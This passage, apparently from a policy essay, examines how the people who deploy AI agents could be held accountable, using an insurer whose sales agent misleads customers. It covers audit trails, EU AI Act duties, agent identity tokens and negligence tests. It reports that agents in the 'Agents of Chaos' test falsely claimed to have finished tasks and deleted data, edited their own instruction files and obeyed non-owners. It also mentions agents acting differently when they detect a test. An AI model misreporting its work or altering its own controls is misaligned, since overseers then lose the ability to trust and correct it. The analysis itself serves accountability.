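- in its own words, with no checks

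The software would record her choice, the time and any warning it showed her. She could still pick the last option, but she could no longer say the question had never come up.

The evidence that this would improve her behaviour is indirect. It comes mainly from the experiments where explicit rules led to less cheating than vague goals, and where few people stayed ignorant once doing so required a choice. But the record of her choice is useful to an investigator even if the screen doesn't change what she chooses.

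The agent can also ask questions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests training agents to ask for clarification when the answer might change what they do. An agent that asked "May I tell customers that this policy covers floods?" would put the director's answer on record. Too many such questions would make the agent tiresome to use, giving her a reason she could defend for switching them off.

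Written limits also settle arguments about what the principal meant. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that a human agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands his task to require. If his principal asks him to send a document overnight, he may choose the courier. If she allows him $100 and he spends $150, he may owe her the other $50. Software can't owe money, so a dispute over an AI agent's authority is about what its principal should pay for, and a vaguer instruction gives her more room to argue.

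But a principal can also write limits to protect herself. The director could add "never mislead a customer" to her instruction and then set a target that no honest seller could reach. If she knew that the newer models Köbis and colleagues tested mostly ignored such general reminders, she could choose one for that reason. The record should therefore include the target and the sales figures she had when she set it.

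A named person could be required to authorise risky tasks in writing before the agent goes ahead. Shavit and colleagues recommend this for actions such as large, irreversible payments. They also suggest that agents stop after a set time until somebody reauthorises them, so that an approval given in March doesn't cover what the agent does in September. A principal can get round the requirement by approving an objective and leaving the method open, as presidential findings show. An authorisation avoids this problem if it specifies an action, such as sending a particular text to 40,000 customers, rather than an aim such as "promote flood cover".

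People also approve things without reading them. Shavit and colleagues warn that reviewers who must make many quick decisions can become a "rubber stamp", and raise minimum review times as a possible remedy. An employee who approves 400 emails an hour has nine seconds for each. A minimum time would slow him down, but it wouldn't make him read them. Recording how long each approval takes and how often he refuses would be more useful. If he approved 3,000 emails in a day and rejected none, that would be evidence against the firm that gave him the job.

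### What to record and who should keep it

A good audit trail follows the principal as well as the agent. Each part answers a particular excuse.

| What to record | Excuse it answers |
|---|---|
| The instruction, and the options the principal turned down | "We never considered that" |
| The agent's permissions, and who granted them | "It went beyond its job" |
| Warnings shown to the principal | "Nobody told us" |
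| Approvals, with the reviewer's name and time taken | "A member of staff checked it" |
| The agent's messages and actions | "Nobody can show that it said so" |
| Changes and deletions | "The records were lost" |

Ordinary software logs record an agent's actions well but often miss how people delegated to it and oversaw it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. The same gap would help the director deny responsibility, since the director's role consists almost entirely of delegation and oversight.

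The agent's own account can't fill that gap. In the two-week test described in *Agents of Chaos*, agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had not, and one said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. They could also edit the files containing their own instructions and memory. The mail server's records are therefore better evidence of what the sales agent sent than the agent's own account.

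Somebody outside the insurer should hold a copy of the audit trail, because a director who chose to delete emails after a week could also delete the original. Investigators recovered Poindexter's messages only because other people controlled the backup tapes. An outside custodian could store an encrypted copy and release the key when a court ordered it.

A cheaper method is for the insurer to keep the records and send the custodian a hash of them every hour. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone changes a word of the file. The custodian can't read customers' emails or trade secrets from the hashes, but can show that someone has altered or destroyed a record. That would be enough to trigger a penalty for missing records, though it would not recover what the agent wrote.

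Neither method captures a private conversation. If the director tells a colleague in the lift to leave the checks off, the audit trail will attribute the choice to the colleague.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies detailed contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

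Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by overriding it. Article 26 requires businesses that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm that gave the job to a junior employee with nine seconds per email would struggle to show that it had complied.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems,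 on quality management, was ready.

Even then, the duties would probably not apply to the sales agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. It also covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not the sale of flood policies by email. If the duties did apply, the director could keep the logs herself and would normally have to hold them for only six months, so they might be gone if a customer's house flooded in the tenth month of the policy.

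### Tying the agent to a person

A principal can also deny that the agent was hers. The insurer can't, because its name is on the policies, but whoever ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have stayed silent. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier linked to its principal, much like a business registration. Most agents could stay anonymous, but a bank could demand the identifier before accepting a payment. Agency law supports disclosure for a similar reason. As Riedl and Desai point out, people need to know who the principal is to decide whether to deal with her.

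*How to Count AIs* proposes a more ambitious scheme, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI agents run this legal entity, and publicly identified people own it. A managing agent receives a master key, a secret code it uses to sign actions for the A-corp, and can issue tokens that give other agents narrower powers. In the paper's example, an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy's token lets it look at the network settings but not change them, and another's lets it spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with a copy can check its token, and an investigator can later trace the token to the master key and the owner.

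The A-corp couldn't disown a copy by arguing that the copy had exceeded its powers, because anything done with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act.

Tokens would be useful inside the insurer too. Suppose the sales agent passed questions about floods to a second agent, which wrote the false emails. The second agent's token would lead back to the sales agent's, and from there to the director who had allowed the sales agent to describe cover freely, so she couldn't say that the technology department had set it up.

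According to the paper, companies already use similar keys for bank transfers and office software, so the technology is mature. But a valid token doesn't show who influenced the agent. The agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes obeyed people who did not own them and were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners. A principal could falsely claim that an outsider had tricked her agent, and only a record of the messages the agent received would disprove the claim.

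A principal can also run an agent with no identifier, so the scheme works only if banks, websites and other businesses refuse to deal with unidentified agents. *How to Count AIs* says that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

Its proposal for limited liability is harder to defend. An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested in it, so the director could run the sales agent through an A-corp that owned almost nothing. According to the paper, courts could still make owners pay if they had badly underfunded the A-corp, used it to hide fraud or directly ordered the wrongdoing. But the director gave no order, and lawyers could argue for years about how much money the A-corp should have had.

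The paper justifies limited liability on the grounds that people can't prevent everything their agents do, so the law also needs a way to influence the agents. An agent that needs the A-corp's money and computing power to reach its goals would have a reason to avoid fines, which might reduce accidents. But limited liability would also let a strategic principal blame the A-corp, a separate entity with its own money. Lawmakers could adopt the keys and public ownership without limited liability.

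### Testing whether a clearer instruction would have helped

To keep attention on the people behind an AI system, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that judges treat three features of the system as evidence about those people. The goal the system pursued bears on their intent, its predictions bear on what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards bear on whether they took care.

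In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent deploys other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material, and the user says he asked only for a report. A judge would look at what the system had been set to achieve. A goal designed to get round copyright protection would be evidence of intent. A broad goal, such as maximising engagement "at all costs" or meeting a bare sales target, might suggest recklessness or negligence.

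To judge the safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang use a test from product liability law, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. They connect it to a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose the agent's lies leave 400 customers wrongly believing that they have flood cover. Each has a 1 per cent chance of a flood during the year, with an average loss of $30,000, so the expected harm is 400 × 0.01 × $30,000, or $120,000. A reviewer who costs $40,000 and catches half the lies would prevent $60,000 of that harm, so a careful insurer would have hired one.

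Suppose an investigator also reran the agent in 200 test conversations with each of three set-ups and got these results:

| Version of the agent | Conversations with a false statement about flood cover |
|---|---|
| As the director set it up | 60 |
| With an added instruction to quote the policy when discussing floods | 8 |
| Able to send only approved wording about cover | 0 |

One extra sentence would have prevented about seven in eight of the lies. Restricting the agent to approved wording might have prevented all of them, although zero lies in 200 conversations is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. If the restricted agent also sold fewer policies, the drop in sales would show roughly how much the insurer gained from the lies.

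The director can fairly object that this test relies on hindsight. The investigator knows which sentence to add because the agent has already told the lie, but the director would have had to think of that sentence beforehand, among many others. The objection fails if the set-up screen offered her approved wording and she turned it down.

The agent's predictions are weaker evidence against the principal. The agent may have noted that a customer would probably misunderstand an email, but she may never have read the note. Mukherjee and Chang would use such a note to show what a reasonable developer or firm should have foreseen. That supports a finding of negligence but does not establish her motive. They also expect a system's goals, risk logs and safeguards to remain available to a court. A developer's design documents are more likely to remain available than emails that an insurer deletes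 after a week.

Reruns can also mislead if the agent behaves better because it detects that it is in a test.

### What an investigator would know about the four insurers

From outside, the four insurers looked alike. With a choice of options at set-up, an audit trail in outside hands, traceable permissions and reruns, an investigator might find something like this:

| Insurer | What the evidence would show |
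|---|---|
| Honest accident | Clean tests before launch, no warning on the screen, and few lies in the reruns |
| Negligence | A warning that the director dismissed after two seconds, and no tests |
| Wilful ignorance | Rising complaints, then an instruction to stop forwarding them |
| Strategic disavowal | A warning that the director opened and read, approved wording that she rejected, and a shorter deletion period that she chose the same afternoon |

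The investigator would know who set up the agent, what the fourth director had been told, which safer option she had and how much difference that option would have made. This would be strong evidence against her, although she could still say that she wanted a faster launch and lower storage costs.

A schemer who knew about the records would instead dismiss the warning after two seconds, like the negligent director, and leave the deletion period alone. But a manager who ignores a plain warning can be liable without proof of a scheme, so she would gain much less by looking careless. In the payoff model, the records raise a2 even if nobody establishes her motive.

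### Privacy, secrets and paperwork

A full record of the agent's emails would contain customers' addresses, finances and perhaps illnesses, so the honest insurer's lawyers had good reason to want the emails deleted. Shavit and colleagues warn that monitoring can make people censor themselves, and that authoritarian governments could use it for control. The insurer could reduce the risk by keeping the agent's statements about cover until the policy ends and deleting the rest sooner.

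Trade secrets cause a similar conflict. Mukherjee and Chang describe two American cases in which people could not examine a secret algorithm that affected them. A federal court sided with Houston teachers who could not check the scores their school district used to judge them. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as they received warnings about its limits. An investigator of the insurer would rarely need the model's inner workings, and the director's instruction and the options she rejected reveal little that a competitor could use.

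Records written with a future investigator in mind are harder to deal with. The director's lawyers could draft a risk assessment that called false statements "unlikely" and file it the day before launch, but an honest company would file much the same document. Investigators can check whether anyone ran the tests mentioned in the assessment and whether the agent's settings match what it describes. Regulators could also make firms submit the assessment before launch, when nobody yet knows which risk the firm will have to explain away.

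### Agents that refuse to break the law

An agent could also refuse to commit the misconduct. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should obey a broad set of laws and refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law for their principals. A human henchman may refuse because he fears prison or has a conscience. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people refused blunt requests to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did.

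O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to treat the law as binding on them directly, because an agent designed only to reduce its principal's expected sanction could do so either by behaving well or by hiding the evidence.

An agent that refuses illegal orders makes misconduct harder to order, but the insurance director never ordered any. A law-following agent would need to check its own plans as well as its instructions. If it did so reliably, it would reject its own idea of sending the false email. In the payoff model, q would fall and loose control would become less profitable.

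The director could get round this by withholding information from the agent. If she gave it a sales brochure but not the list of exclusions, it could tell customers that floods were covered without knowing that this was false. She could also divide the work, so that one agent wrote the sales claims and another, which never saw the policy, sent them. Or she could choose a different model. Riedl and Desai note that training often leads models to refuse harmful requests, but that malicious users can run models without this training.

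Refusals aren't dependable either. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part in the Hugging Face intrusion, while others carried on. But a refusal recorded in the audit trail is useful evidence. If the sales agent refused to send an email on Monday and the director replaced the agent with a more compliant model on Tuesday, she would have trouble explaining the change.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

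The director who stopped staff from forwarding complaints wanted to remain officially unaware of them. A duty to report incidents makes that harder. Two laws create such a duty, though neither was written for cases like the misleading insurance emails. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will generally have to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report certain critical safety incidents.

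Both deadlines also depend on somebody finding out, so a firm that avoids finding out can delay them. Customer complaints would be a better trigger for the insurer. If ten customers reported the same false statement, the complaints system could automatically notify the board and the regulator, even if the director had read none of them.

Companies will hesitate to report incidents that might be used against them. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar scheme for AI agents would let a schemer report deliberate misconduct as unintentional, so regulators should withhold the protection from firms whose records are missing.

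Reports from hundreds of firms would also show regulators how often careful firms have incidents, so they could compare the insurer's incident rate with that.

Employees can reveal what no automatic report contains, such as unrecorded conversations. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires firms with at least 50 workers to provide a channel for reports, acknowledge each one within seven days and give feedback within three months. Once a firm has acknowledged a report, it can hardly claim that nobody told it about the problem. If it punishes the employee who made the report, it must prove that it had another reason. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act.

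AI agents reduce the number of people who could blow the whistle. An insurer that wanted to mislead customers about floods once needed dozens of salespeople, any of whom might have talked. With an AI agent, it may need only the director and the engineer who changed the deletion period. If the engineer reports the director anonymously, the director will still know who did it. Protection from dismissal therefore matters more than anonymity, and a financial reward might too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.
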